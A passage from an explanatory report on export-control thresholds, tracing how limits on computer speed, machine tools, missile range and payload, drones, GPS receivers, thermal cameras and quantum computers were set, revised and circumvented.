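| August 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 from January 2000 | Computers up to 6,500 too widely available to control; eight-processor Intel machines expected at about 12,300 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 from August 2000 | Rapid advances in microprocessors; wide commercial availability up to 12,500 |
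| October 2000, announced in August | 28,000 | 28,000 | Wide commercial availability up to 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Wide availability, including the power of clustered personal computers |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Wide availability; 32-processor servers expected in early 2002 |

Nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programs still needed a license below these limits.

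The civilian limit rose 27-fold in the 31 months from August 1999 to March 2002, doubling about every six and a half months, far faster than computers were improving. But it had not changed between January 1996 and August 1999, and measured from January 1996 it doubled about every 15 months. Most of the increase was catching up, since a limit that had doubled every 18 months from 1996 would have reached about 120,000 MTOPS by March 2002.

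Officials based the early limits on products that Intel was about to sell. In November 1999, GAO published Intel's estimates that a four-processor machine with the chips due in mid-2000 would reach 6,250 MTOPS and an eight-processor machine 12,251. The new limits were just above these, at 6,500 for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones. The two limits differed because officials judged that customers could assemble a four-processor machine more easily than an eight-processor one.

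The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* kept separate limits in March 2000. By October, government agencies had decided that good processors, circuit boards and operating systems were available everywhere and that the difference had disappeared. A second rule with the same title set a single limit of 28,000 MTOPS, slightly above the 26,000 that officials expected from eight-processor machines in early 2001.

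Officials now based the limits only on what they thought they could control, and no longer on military need. The Stanford study of 1995 had recommended a limit between what buyers could get anyway and what important military uses required. In July 1999 the White House told Congress that computers of every speed had significant military uses, so any limit would leave some of those uses below it. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), repeats the popular example of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, which engineers designed on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS.

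GAO doubted that they had shown even that. The Defense Department expected companies to make four- and eight-processor machines in the millions, but an industry study that the department had used forecast sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines. Three of the largest sellers said that customers had to come back to them before adding a Pentium III processor to an eight-processor machine. GAO asked the Commerce Department to define "widely available" and "controllability," and Commerce answered that the terms required judgment. GAO was right about the missing definitions, but the forecast sales it cited were far above several thousand machines, the point at which even the most optimistic manufacturers had expected to lose track of them.

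### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

Apple announced the Power Mac G4, a consumer desktop computer, at the end of August 1999 and advertised it as a supercomputer. One television commercial showed it surrounded by tanks and claimed that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time.

The claim had some basis. According to GAO, the 400-megahertz version of the Motorola chip in the G4 was rated at 2,469 MTOPS, above the 2,000 line for tier 3. But the government classified the computer as a dual-use product on the Commerce Department's list, not as a weapon, and the 2,000 figure had never become the legal definition of a supercomputer. AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon, a desktop chip available by October 1999, also crossed the line, with a rating of 2,130. Intel's fastest Pentium III that month was rated at 1,710, about 15 percent below it.

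Under the rule, Apple could sell the G4 without a license in Europe, Japan, Latin America and most of Asia. For civilian buyers in tier 3, the exporter had to give the ten days' notice that the 1997 law required and report the shipment afterward. The exporter needed a license to sell to military buyers there.

These requirements affected the G4 for less than five months. When Apple announced the computer, the Bureau of Export Administration had already published the date the limit would rise, January 23, 2000. The new limit of 6,500 MTOPS was well above the 4,630 of even the 750-megahertz G4 that Motorola expected to sell later that year. Without the 1997 law's 180-day waiting period, the new limit would have taken effect before the G4 went on sale.

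Sony began selling the PlayStation 2 in Japan in March 2000, and in April the press reported that Japan's trade ministry had put the console and its memory card under export control. The ministry treated them as general-purpose goods with possible military uses, and news reports said the console's fast image processing might help guide a missile. Anyone sending more than 50,000 yen's worth abroad needed the ministry's permission. A console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveler could take one abroad without permission, but a dealer needed it to ship two.

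The rule required a license but did not ban exports, and Sony had the most reason of any exporter to apply. Sony launched the console in the United States in October 2000 and in Europe in November. It is unclear when the ministry formally dropped the requirement, but it cannot have kept Sony out of the American market for much more than six months.

In both cases, a limit meant for rare machines applied to a product that a company planned to sell by the million. The cases show how little room was left under the limits, but not that a foreign army gained anything from these products. Raising the American limit solved Apple's problem at once, but did nothing about buyers who wanted many computers instead of a faster one.

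### Clusters of ordinary computers

The US rules rated each computer on a local network separately, as described earlier, so a buyer could assemble a powerful system entirely from machines below the limit. Take the fastest Pentium III of October 1999, at 1,710 MTOPS. If officials had applied the CTP formula to sixty of these chips, each with its own memory and a fast connection, the result would have been

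1,710 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 28 × 0.60) ≈ 70,000 MTOPS.

That is two and a half times the limit of 28,000 the administration announced the following August. Yet none of the sixty computers would have needed a license, or even the advance notice required for a G4.

Clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS in May 1999, according to a Commerce Department advisory committee cited in a December 2000 GAO report. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure in February 2000. Livermore's analysts warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security." They thought it inconsistent to require a license for a single machine when a buyer could link uncontrolled ones to get more power. GAO concluded that the system of controlling individual computers was ineffective.

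Livermore's analysis explained why clusters had become much easier to build in three years. Linking computers added just 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The software needed to link them was widely available, and some of it was free on the internet. Programming a cluster was no different from programming most commercial parallel computers, and universities around the world taught the subject.

GAO found clusters in countries the controls were meant to restrict. The Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country, had built one from ordinary parts. Another Indian facility advertised a new design that linked workstations with commercially available connections. That facility was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that might divert products to weapons programs. An American company needed a license to sell the facility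 a controlled computer, but the parts for a cluster were on sale worldwide.

Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, and that Los Alamos staff were in contact with foreign builders working on the same kinds of technical problems. They also stressed that clusters were harder to run than to build. A laboratory had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between processors, disks and long-term storage. Manufacturers of large computers supplied software that did this automatically, but the staff running a homemade cluster had to do it by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this would matter less in India and China, where skilled labor was plentiful and cheap.

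Clusters also had technical limits. The best ones reached up to about a third of the performance of the best large parallel computers of the time. Some problems do not divide into parts that separate computers can work on at once, and battlefield systems may need answers faster than a cluster can deliver. If any of these applications were important to a foreign military, an export limit on single machines could still help. The White House acknowledged in August 2000 that a small number of such applications existed but did not identify them.

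### An invalid measure

By 2000, government experts and computer companies had told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a license. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how long the processor waited for data from memory and how quickly data moved inside the machine. At a Defense Department meeting in December 1997, specialists had still considered MTOPS adequate for a single processor, although they found that a whole system's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

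This criticism also applies to the figure of 70,000 MTOPS. GAO itself warned that multiplying one computer's rating by the number of computers does not rate a cluster accurately, because it ignores the time the computers spend dividing up the work and exchanging results. The real gap between clusters and the 28,000 limit may therefore have been smaller than the figures suggest. But the argument against the rule did not need a very precise estimate, because the theoretical figure was two and a half times the limit and the legal limit was itself expressed in theoretical operations.

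The White House's reports to Congress that year discussed clusters in general but left out the 70,000 figure. GAO thought that including it would have revealed that the controls did not work. The reports also left out most of the military uses the law required them to cover. The 1998 Stanford study listed 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but GAO could find only 22 of them in the August report. Forty-seven of the 172 fell between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the administration had just freed for civilian buyers.

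The next increase came within weeks of GAO's report. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), officials for the first time gave clusters of personal computers as a reason for raising the limit. The new limit, 85,000 MTOPS, was slightly above the performance of the best clusters GAO had described. President Clinton, then in his last days in office, called for an end to export controls on high-performance computers, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount, but kept the limit because the 1997 law required one. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, also recommended dropping MTOPS in 2001. But in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's computer provisions.

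### The market that did not arrive

On January 2, 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the limit would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The Federal Register (2002) notice that put the increase into effect cited the widespread availability of computers. In the report to Congress, officials had predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and had named ten companies that would make them.

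GAO contacted the ten companies and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making such a server. A market research firm had found no shipments in the first quarter. Some of the other companies planned to start in 2003 or later, while others had no plans because they saw too little software and too few customers for such powerful machines.

The forecast had come from the industry. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, a trade group, had asked for a higher limit in August 2001, and industry representatives told Defense Department officials that 32-processor servers would soon flood the market. They also said that China was the important long-term customer and that foreign competitors would take the business if the limit was not raised. The Commerce Department could have checked with a formal study of foreign availability, but senior officials told GAO that they did not have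 the resources.

The export figures gave little sign of urgency. In 2001 companies applied for only 16 licenses to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved 15, including six for sales to China. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India that year. Requiring licenses for so few machines could not have cost the industry much.

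GAO also objected that the administration had not considered what the computers could do for a foreign military. Machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. In 2001 the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons program had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's weapons designers. That finding supports GAO's demand for an assessment, but it is a weak argument for keeping the limit at 85,000 MTOPS, because that limit was already more than eight times the 10,000 MTOPS level.

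The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps, but argued that the main conclusion still held because buyers could link smaller computers into clusters. In response, GAO cited an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which found that a cluster was not comparable in capability to a single large machine. GAO added that the higher limit would let countries buy computers they had found difficult to build.

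This was a change of emphasis for GAO, which had told Congress twenty months earlier that clusters made the controls ineffective. The two positions are compatible if the limit never stopped anyone from getting computing power but made it less convenient and less reliable. Whether that inconvenience justified a licensing system depends on how much it slowed weapons programs, which nobody in the government had studied, although GAO had been asking for such a study since 1998.

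The United States had also acted alone. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still controlled computers above 28,000 MTOPS, so American exporters could sell more powerful machines without a license than their competitors could. State Department officials worried that acting alone would make it harder to reach agreement on other products. The members accepted 190,000 MTOPS that December, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2003) made it the general control level. Exporters then no longer needed a license or a license exception for computers below that level, unless they were selling to embargoed or sanctioned countries.

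In January 2003, following a Wassenaar decision, the US government dropped the license requirement for exporting most general-purpose microprocessors, whatever their speed. Exporters still needed a license for terrorism-supporting countries and for military uses in countries such as China and Russia. The limit on complete computers stayed in place, but their most important component was now easy to buy. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1999 rules, exporting an ordinary 2004 desktop could therefore have required a license, even for a civilian buyer in China.

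### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar states agreed to replace composite theoretical performance with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). One teraflops is a trillion floating-point operations per second. In a letter of February 3, 2006, reproduced by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), President Bush told Congress that the new threshold for tier 3 would be 0.75 WT.

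The calculation is much simpler than the old one. For each processor, the exporter takes R, the peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in teraflops. The exporter multiplies it by a weight W and adds up the results:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Arithmetic on shorter numbers and fixed-point arithmetic do not count.

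An ordinary processor that runs at 3 gigahertz and completes four 64-bit operations per cycle has a peak rate of 12 billion operations per second, or 0.012 teraflops. Its APP is 0.3 × 0.012 = 0.0036 WT, so a computer could contain 208 of these processors before passing 0.75 WT. A vector processor of the same speed has an APP of 0.0108 WT, so the maximum would be 69.

The heavier weight for vector processors fits what officials had learned about clusters. In 2000 a Defense Department official told GAO that the machines still worth controlling were traditional supercomputers from companies such as Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, because they could solve military problems that clusters could not. Industry experts put the market for them at about 300 machines a year, few enough for a seller to keep track of.

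The new formula also hid a large increase in the limit. Suppose that a computer exactly at the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS has 32 equal processors with separate memories and fast connections. Under the old weights, they count as 24.25 processors, so each has a rating of about 7,835 MTOPS. At 64 bits, one theoretical operation is one actual operation, so the whole machine can do at most about 250 billion operations per second, or 0.25 teraflops. With ordinary processors, that is 0.075 WT. The first APP limit was therefore about ten times as high as the limit it replaced, or a little over three times as high for vector machines.

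In its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*, GAO (2006) concluded that the administration had again failed to fully address the three matters the law required: foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. Congress therefore did not receive a full account of the change's implications.

Even so, 0.75 WT was well below the world's best machines. IBM had reached 92 teraflops by January 2005, which is about 28 WT with the lower weight, or 37 times the new limit. Governments then raised the limit repeatedly, to 29 WT by 2018 and 70 WT by 2023, 93 times the original figure. Over those 17 years it doubled about every 2.6 years, much more slowly than the MTOPS limits had. Del Sozzo and colleagues found roughly the same pace for the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's datacenter chips. APP was keeping up reasonably well as a measure of traditional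 scientific computers.

### Why a 64-bit measure missed AI chips

Scientists use 64-bit numbers when small rounding errors would build up over a long calculation, as they can in simulations of weather, aircraft or nuclear explosions. These were among the main uses officials had worried about since the 1990s, so a 64-bit measure made sense in 2006. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, need much less precision. Developers can train them largely with 16-bit numbers and often run them with 8-bit or shorter ones. Chip makers can fit many more circuits for these shorter numbers onto the same area of silicon, so AI chips gained most of their speed in arithmetic that APP does not count.

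Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a peak speed of 19.5 teraflops at 64 bits and 312 teraflops at 16 bits. Even with the higher weight, its APP is 0.9 × 19.5, or about 17.6 WT, well below the limit of 29 WT at the time. A chip with the same 16-bit speed and no 64-bit arithmetic would have an APP of zero.

Composite theoretical performance, the measure that governments abandoned in 2006, had many faults, but it would have reflected more of the A100's power because it counted more than one kind of arithmetic. It gave 16-bit operations half the weight of 64-bit ones, and the A100 is 16 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, so the chip's rating would have been eight times the rating for its 64-bit arithmetic alone.

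An APP limit low enough to cover AI chips with little 64-bit capability would also have covered ordinary scientific computers, and it would still have missed chips with no 64-bit capability. When the United States began restricting AI chips in 2022, it instead used a measure now called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations.

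## Limits on machine tools, missiles, satellite receivers and thermal cameras

Governments had to keep raising their computer limits because computers kept getting faster. Other limits concern tasks that hardly change, such as delivering a warhead 300 kilometers or machining a ship's propeller. If rapid product improvement is what makes limits obsolete, these should last longer.

### Machine tools and the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

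A machine tool cuts metal into shape, and each direction in which it can move or turn the cutter or workpiece is called an axis. A machine that moves two axes together can follow a curve on a flat surface. One that moves five together can keep the cutter at the right angle across a twisted surface, such as a propeller blade. Smoother blades make less noise in the water, so navies wanted these machines for building submarines. CoCom's members banned selling the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more independent axes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

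In 1979 and 1980, Soviet officials hinted to Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company 50.8 percent owned by Toshiba, that they wanted banned equipment. Toshiba Machine's president told the head of export sales to win the order by any means, according to a report cited in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. The buyer, a Soviet trade organization called Tekmashimport with links to the KGB, approached the company through a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, brokered the sale. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers to control the machines.

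The companies got export approval in both countries by describing the goods as less capable than they were.

| Date | What the companies sold | What they told officials |
|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | Four Toshiba MBP-110 milling machines that moved nine axes together, for $17.4 million | Model TDP 70/110, with two axes, for a civilian electric power plant in Leningrad |
| Same deal | Kongsberg NC-2000 controllers, with software for designing and making propellers | Spare parts and controls for the two-axis model |
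| April 1983 | Four Toshiba five-axis milling machines, for $10.7 million | Drilling machines |

Each of the nine-axis machines was two stories high, weighed more than 220 metric tons and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. But Japan's licensing system relied largely on companies to describe their exports truthfully, the National Academies found. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg also altered the first four machines to a lower standard before shipping them, according to an investigation for Toshiba reported by The Christian Science Monitor. Specialists then set up the machines' controls at the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, under a five-year service agreement.

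Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of the small trading company tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom in Paris. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and connected this with other evidence.

In 1987 the Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. Two senior executives of the parent company resigned. *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Toshiba Machine officials admitted falsifying documents. Norwegian authorities closed Kongsberg's trading company. The US government declined to renew another Toshiba subsidiary's distribution license, according to a document in CIA files (1987), and a member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public.

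The harm is much harder to establish than the fraud. King's College London repeats allegations that the machines made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter and cost the US Navy between $1 billion and $100 billion. The upper figure is a hundred times the lower, so the estimate is little more than a guess. An official statement of September 18, published by the Reagan Library (1987), described the sale as a graphic example of damage to the allies' security but opposed focusing on the two companies when the larger problem was weak national controls.

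Toshiba argued that the Soviets already had similar French equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The defense was convenient, but Norwegian investigators found reason to take it seriously. They named six other companies, in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain, that they suspected of supplying milling equipment in breach of CoCom's rules, the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports.

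The dates also weaken the larger claims. Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, and the Soviet navy began launching quieter submarines in the late 1970s. A submarine's noise depends partly on how well its builders isolate the engines from the hull. The machines probably helped the Soviets make better propellers, and more of them, but they cannot have started the improvement.

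The axis limit itself was well chosen. The Soviet buyers wanted a banned machine because a permitted one could not do the job, and officials would have refused the sale if they had known what the machine was. But over the following decades, five-axis machines became ordinary equipment in factories that make turbine blades, molds and medical implants. The Wassenaar Arrangement's members therefore combined the number of axes with limits on accuracy. In the mid-2010s they switched from positioning accuracy, which is how close the cutter comes to its intended position, to repeatability, which is how closely it returns to the same position each time. The limit for a small five-axis milling machine became 0.9 micrometers, roughly one-eightieth of the width of a human hair. Since 2022 the United States and the European Union have banned most sales of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia,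 regardless of accuracy.

### Where 300 kilometers and 500 kilograms came from

The Missile Technology Control Regime's limits on range and payload have not changed since the G7 countries announced them in April 1987. Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997) traces them to the late 1970s, when American officials saw that Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India were building rockets with parts and knowledge from a few industrial countries. President Reagan ordered controls in November 1982, and negotiations with the other six governments lasted until 1987.

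*The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier, 1995) is a first-hand history of the talks by one of the American negotiators. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) quotes Speier's explanation of the numbers, which is that a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms and that 300 kilometers is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where a country might use one. Negotiators mainly had the Middle East in mind. According to *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994), the Canadian government gave the same reasons and added that 300 kilometers was a convenient figure that governments could agree on and enforce.

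Some important missiles also fell just under the range limit. The Soviet Union had sold the Scud-B, with a range of 280 kilometers, to several Arab countries, and in the 1980s China developed the M-11, with the same range, for export.

The negotiators included rockets for launching satellites because their technology is virtually identical to that of ballistic missiles, though the United States needed about 18 months to persuade all its partners to agree. They left out piloted aircraft, although many could carry a nuclear weapon much farther than 300 kilometers. A Reagan administration official explained that missiles offered more speed and surprise, and that the aircraft market would be harder to control because it was decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

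### Trading payload for range

A missile flies farther with a lighter payload, so a seller can describe the same missile in different ways. Two formulas give a rough idea of the effect. They ignore air resistance, the pull of gravity while the engine is burning and the curvature of the earth:

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

R = v²/g

Here v is the missile's top speed, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after it burns its propellant, R is its maximum range and g is 9.81 meters per second squared. Suppose a missile has 700 kilograms of structure, 1,580 kilograms of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2,300 meters per second.

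| Payload | Mass before and after burning | Top speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 3,080 and 1,500 kg | 1,655 m/s | 279 km |
| 500 kg | 2,780 and 1,200 kg | 1,932 m/s | 381 km |

A seller who quotes the first line of the table appears to stay under the range limit, but the buyer can fit a lighter warhead and get the performance in the second line. The M-11 raised this problem because analysts usually put its payload at about 800 kilograms. In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese and Pakistani organizations over transfers of M-11 technology.

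The two governments settled the question of measurement in October 1994. According to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), China agreed to ban exports of any ground-to-ground missile with the "inherent capability" to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The ban covered any such missile that could generate enough energy for that flight, whatever its advertised or demonstrated performance. In return, the United States lifted its sanctions on the Chinese organizations. China's promise was stricter than the regime's rule, which allows rare exceptions.

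The payload limit had a different weakness, because chemical and biological warheads can weigh far less than 500 kilograms. Inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found that the country had designed such warheads for several missiles. In response, the members kept both numerical limits but tightened the rules in 1992 and 1993. They extended the strong presumption of refusal to any missile if a government judged that the buyer intended it for weapons of mass destruction, and they required a license for missiles with a range of 300 kilometers or more, whatever their payload.

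Spector credits diplomacy based on the regime's standards with helping to end the Condor II, a missile project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, along with programs in Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan. He acknowledges that changes of government and the end of the Cold War helped in almost every case. Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India still expanded their missile forces. The Condor II also shows that a good definition achieves little without enforcement, since West European companies supplied the project while several of their governments belonged to the regime.

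In 2001 South Korea agreed with the United States to limit the range of its missiles to 300 kilometers. The two governments later raised the limit, and in 2021 they dropped it because North Korea's growing arsenal had made it unattractive to both.

### Slow drones under a missile rule

The 1987 definition of a missile included unpiloted aircraft, which at the time mostly meant cruise missiles, target drones and small reconnaissance craft. By the 2010s, armies wanted large drones such as the American Reaper, which can carry more than 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometers. Under the regime, governments were therefore supposed to treat a request for a Reaper much like a request for a ballistic missile.

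The United States began proposing changes in 2017. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) explains that the regime's members decide everything by consensus, and the proposals were not adopted. On July 24, 2020, the Trump administration instead reinterpreted the rule for US exports, announcing that it would treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometers per hour as part of the regime's less restricted category. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator, the Reaper and the larger Global Hawk among the drones affected.

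The third number, speed, separated drones from cruise missiles, which range and payload could not do. A Reaper drone flies at less than 500 kilometers per hour, while a Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020), the official defense of the policy, presented it as a responsible way to apply the existing presumption of refusal. The Biden administration kept the policy. In January 2025, President Biden also told agencies to be more flexible about exporting some of the most restricted missiles, drones and space rockets to partners with strong export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New guidance for missile technology exports*.

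The second Trump administration went further on September 15, 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of piloted fighter aircraft. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to make the United States the leading drone supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper drones.

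The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) records fears that a hostile buyer could turn a drone into a cruise missile or use it to spread chemical or biological agents, although RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk of conversion into cruise missiles. Vann Van Diepen, who ran American missile nonproliferation policy for many years, warned in 2018 that members might later use the argument for looser drone controls to relax controls on conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Some analysts would welcome that, and CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that many of the conditions of 1987 no longer exist and that the United States should deliberately supply its partners with better missiles.

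The Missile Technology Control Regime still sets its limits at a range of 300 kilometers and a payload of 500 kilograms. But the United States, the largest arms exporter, now treats large drones as the regime's negotiators treated piloted aircraft in 1987. Its reasons are similar, since other countries sell large drones and the market is too valuable to give up.

### Satellite receivers that switch off

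A Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver could guide a missile, so American officials looked for a limit that would not restrict ordinary navigation. For years the US Munitions List covered receivers designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometers) and at 1,000 knots (about 1,850 kilometers per hour) or more. Engineers still call these figures the "CoCom limits."

Missiles fly much faster and higher than civilian aircraft. An airliner flies at about 500 knots and 40,000 feet. By the simplified formula above, a missile with a range of 300 kilometers reaches more than 3,300 knots and climbs to about 75 kilometers. Even Concorde, which flew faster than 1,000 knots, stayed at or below 60,000 feet, so its receivers did not need to work above both limits at once.

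Makers complied through software. Receivers already calculate speed and altitude, so a few lines of code can stop them from reporting a position above the limits. The rule covered only receivers that worked beyond both limits at once, but some makers programmed theirs to stop when either one was passed. This caused trouble for hobbyists who fly weather balloons and cameras, because their balloons often climb to 30 kilometers while drifting no faster than the wind. A receiver that stops reporting at 18 kilometers can lose the balloon's position for the highest part of the flight. Balloonists learned to look for models that apply the two limits together or have a higher altitude limit. The Swiss maker u-blox, for example, specifies a maximum speed of 500 meters per second and a maximum altitude of 80 kilometers for its recent receivers.

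Builders of small satellites, however, need a receiver with the cut-offs removed, because a satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.5 kilometers per second, far beyond both limits. Such receivers cost more and may need an export license, which is a burden for a university team with a small budget.

Anyone with the right skills can avoid the cut-offs by writing the receiver's software, and free programs that turn a general-purpose radio into a satellite receiver have been available for years. The limits also don't affect slow, low-flying weapons such as propeller-driven attack drones, which fly at a few hundred kilometers per hour and can use the same kind of receiver as a delivery van.

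In 2014 the Commerce Department took over licensing for most commercial satellites, but GPS receivers stayed on the munitions list, according to a presentation by Wolf, the Commerce official then in charge of export controls. The United States has since moved toward the missile regime's standard for receivers on aircraft, which is a speed of more than 600 meters per second (about 1,170 knots) with no altitude limit. Entry 7A105 of the Commerce Control List, summarized in Open Gov's *Group A*, covers these receivers. The speed limit has changed little, even though billions of phones now contain satellite receivers.

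### Thermal cameras at nine frames per second

Thermal cameras form an image from heat, so they work in darkness and through smoke. Electricians, firefighters and soldiers all use them. The US government separates civilian from military users partly by frame rate, the number of images a camera produces each second. The main control entry does not cover many uncooled cameras that produce nine or fewer images a second.

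A thermal camera with a low frame rate is adequate for finding a hot wire in a wall but poor for aiming at something that moves. A vehicle crossing the view at 20 meters per second travels 2.2 meters between images at nine frames per second and 0.33 meters at 60. The Federal Register (2009) gives essentially this reason for basing controls on frame rate, saying that faster cameras record a moving object's path in more detail.

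Makers met the limit by slowing down their existing cameras. Infrared Cameras Inc.'s *Exportable and Embargoed Countries for Thermal Infrared Imaging Camera Sales* says that most countries can buy its 640-by-480-pixel cameras if the company slows them to nine frames per second. OEM Cameras' *Exportation Conditions* sorts products into "full frame rate" and "slow frame rate." A Department of Energy guide lists a security camera that runs at either 25 or 8.3 frames per second. The slower rate is what the camera would produce if it sent only every third image.

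A buyer who can restore the missing frames in a thermal camera limited to nine frames per second has a fast camera. In May 2009, US regulators therefore began requiring a license to export software that could raise the frame rate of such cameras above that limit. The same rule made it easier to sell somewhat better cameras to 36 friendly countries, if the cameras ran at no more than 60 frames per second and had no more than 111,000 sensor elements. The limit on elements is just high enough to include a common sensor size, 384 by 288, which has 110,592.

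In 2016 regulators tightened the controls again by requiring a license to sell even nine-frame cameras to military users anywhere except Canada. They dropped this requirement for close allies in March 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) explains that officials had approved thousands of applications for these countries and refused none. By then, factories outside the United States, including in China, were making the cameras in large numbers, and building operators had used them to check visitors for fever during the COVID-19 pandemic.

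The limit of nine frames per second remained in the 2024 rules. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Thermal imaging camera reporting* still required exporters to report some larger shipments of faster thermal cameras bound for allied countries.

### Quantum computers from 34 qubits

In September 2024 the United States introduced a ceiling on quantum computers, which were improving much faster than cameras or rockets. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A large, accurate machine could break much of today's public-key cryptography, but current machines make too many errors. The US rule therefore combines the number of working qubits with the error rate of the controlled-NOT gate, a basic operation on two qubits.

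| Connected, working qubits | The rule covers machines with an error rate of |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

Britain, France, Canada and several other countries adopted the same figures at about the same time, without explaining how they had chosen them. The lowest, 34 qubits, is puzzling because a conventional computer can do anything that a quantum computer of about that size can. Simulating a 34-qubit machine exactly requires storing 2³⁴ numbers, which take up about 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each and fit on a single large server. Officials probably wanted to control the designs and manufacturing skills that would lead to better machines.

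A commercial machine soon came close to one of the table's thresholds. In November 2025 Quantinuum, an American-British company, launched Helios, which has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08 percent. The rule covers a machine with fewer than 100 qubits only if its error rate is 0.01 percent or less, so Helios falls outside it. With two more qubits and the same error rate, Helios would be covered, though Quantinuum may have had purely technical reasons for stopping at 98.

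The European Union added quantum computers to its common control list in 2025. It is unclear whether the United States has revised its own figures since 2024.

### Whether physical limits last longer

| Limit | Period | What happened to the number | What weakened the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile range and payload | 1987 to 2026 | No change | Lighter warheads, large drones, weak enforcement |
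| Receiver speed | 1990s to 2026 | From about 515 to 600 meters per second | Homemade software, slow drones |
| Thermal camera frame rate | 2009 or earlier to 2024 or later | No change | Restored frame rates, foreign manufacturers |
| Machine tool axes | By 1981 to 2026 | More axes allowed, with accuracy limits added | False paperwork, spread of five-axis machines |
| Computer speed, for civilian buyers in countries such as China | 1996 to 2002 | Rose 27-fold | Faster ordinary computers, clusters |

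Limits tied to physical tasks lasted longer. A programmer can find a way to run the same simulation on a slower computer, but nobody can reduce the energy needed to carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometers. The speed of a ballistic missile and the distance a target moves between two images are just as fixed.

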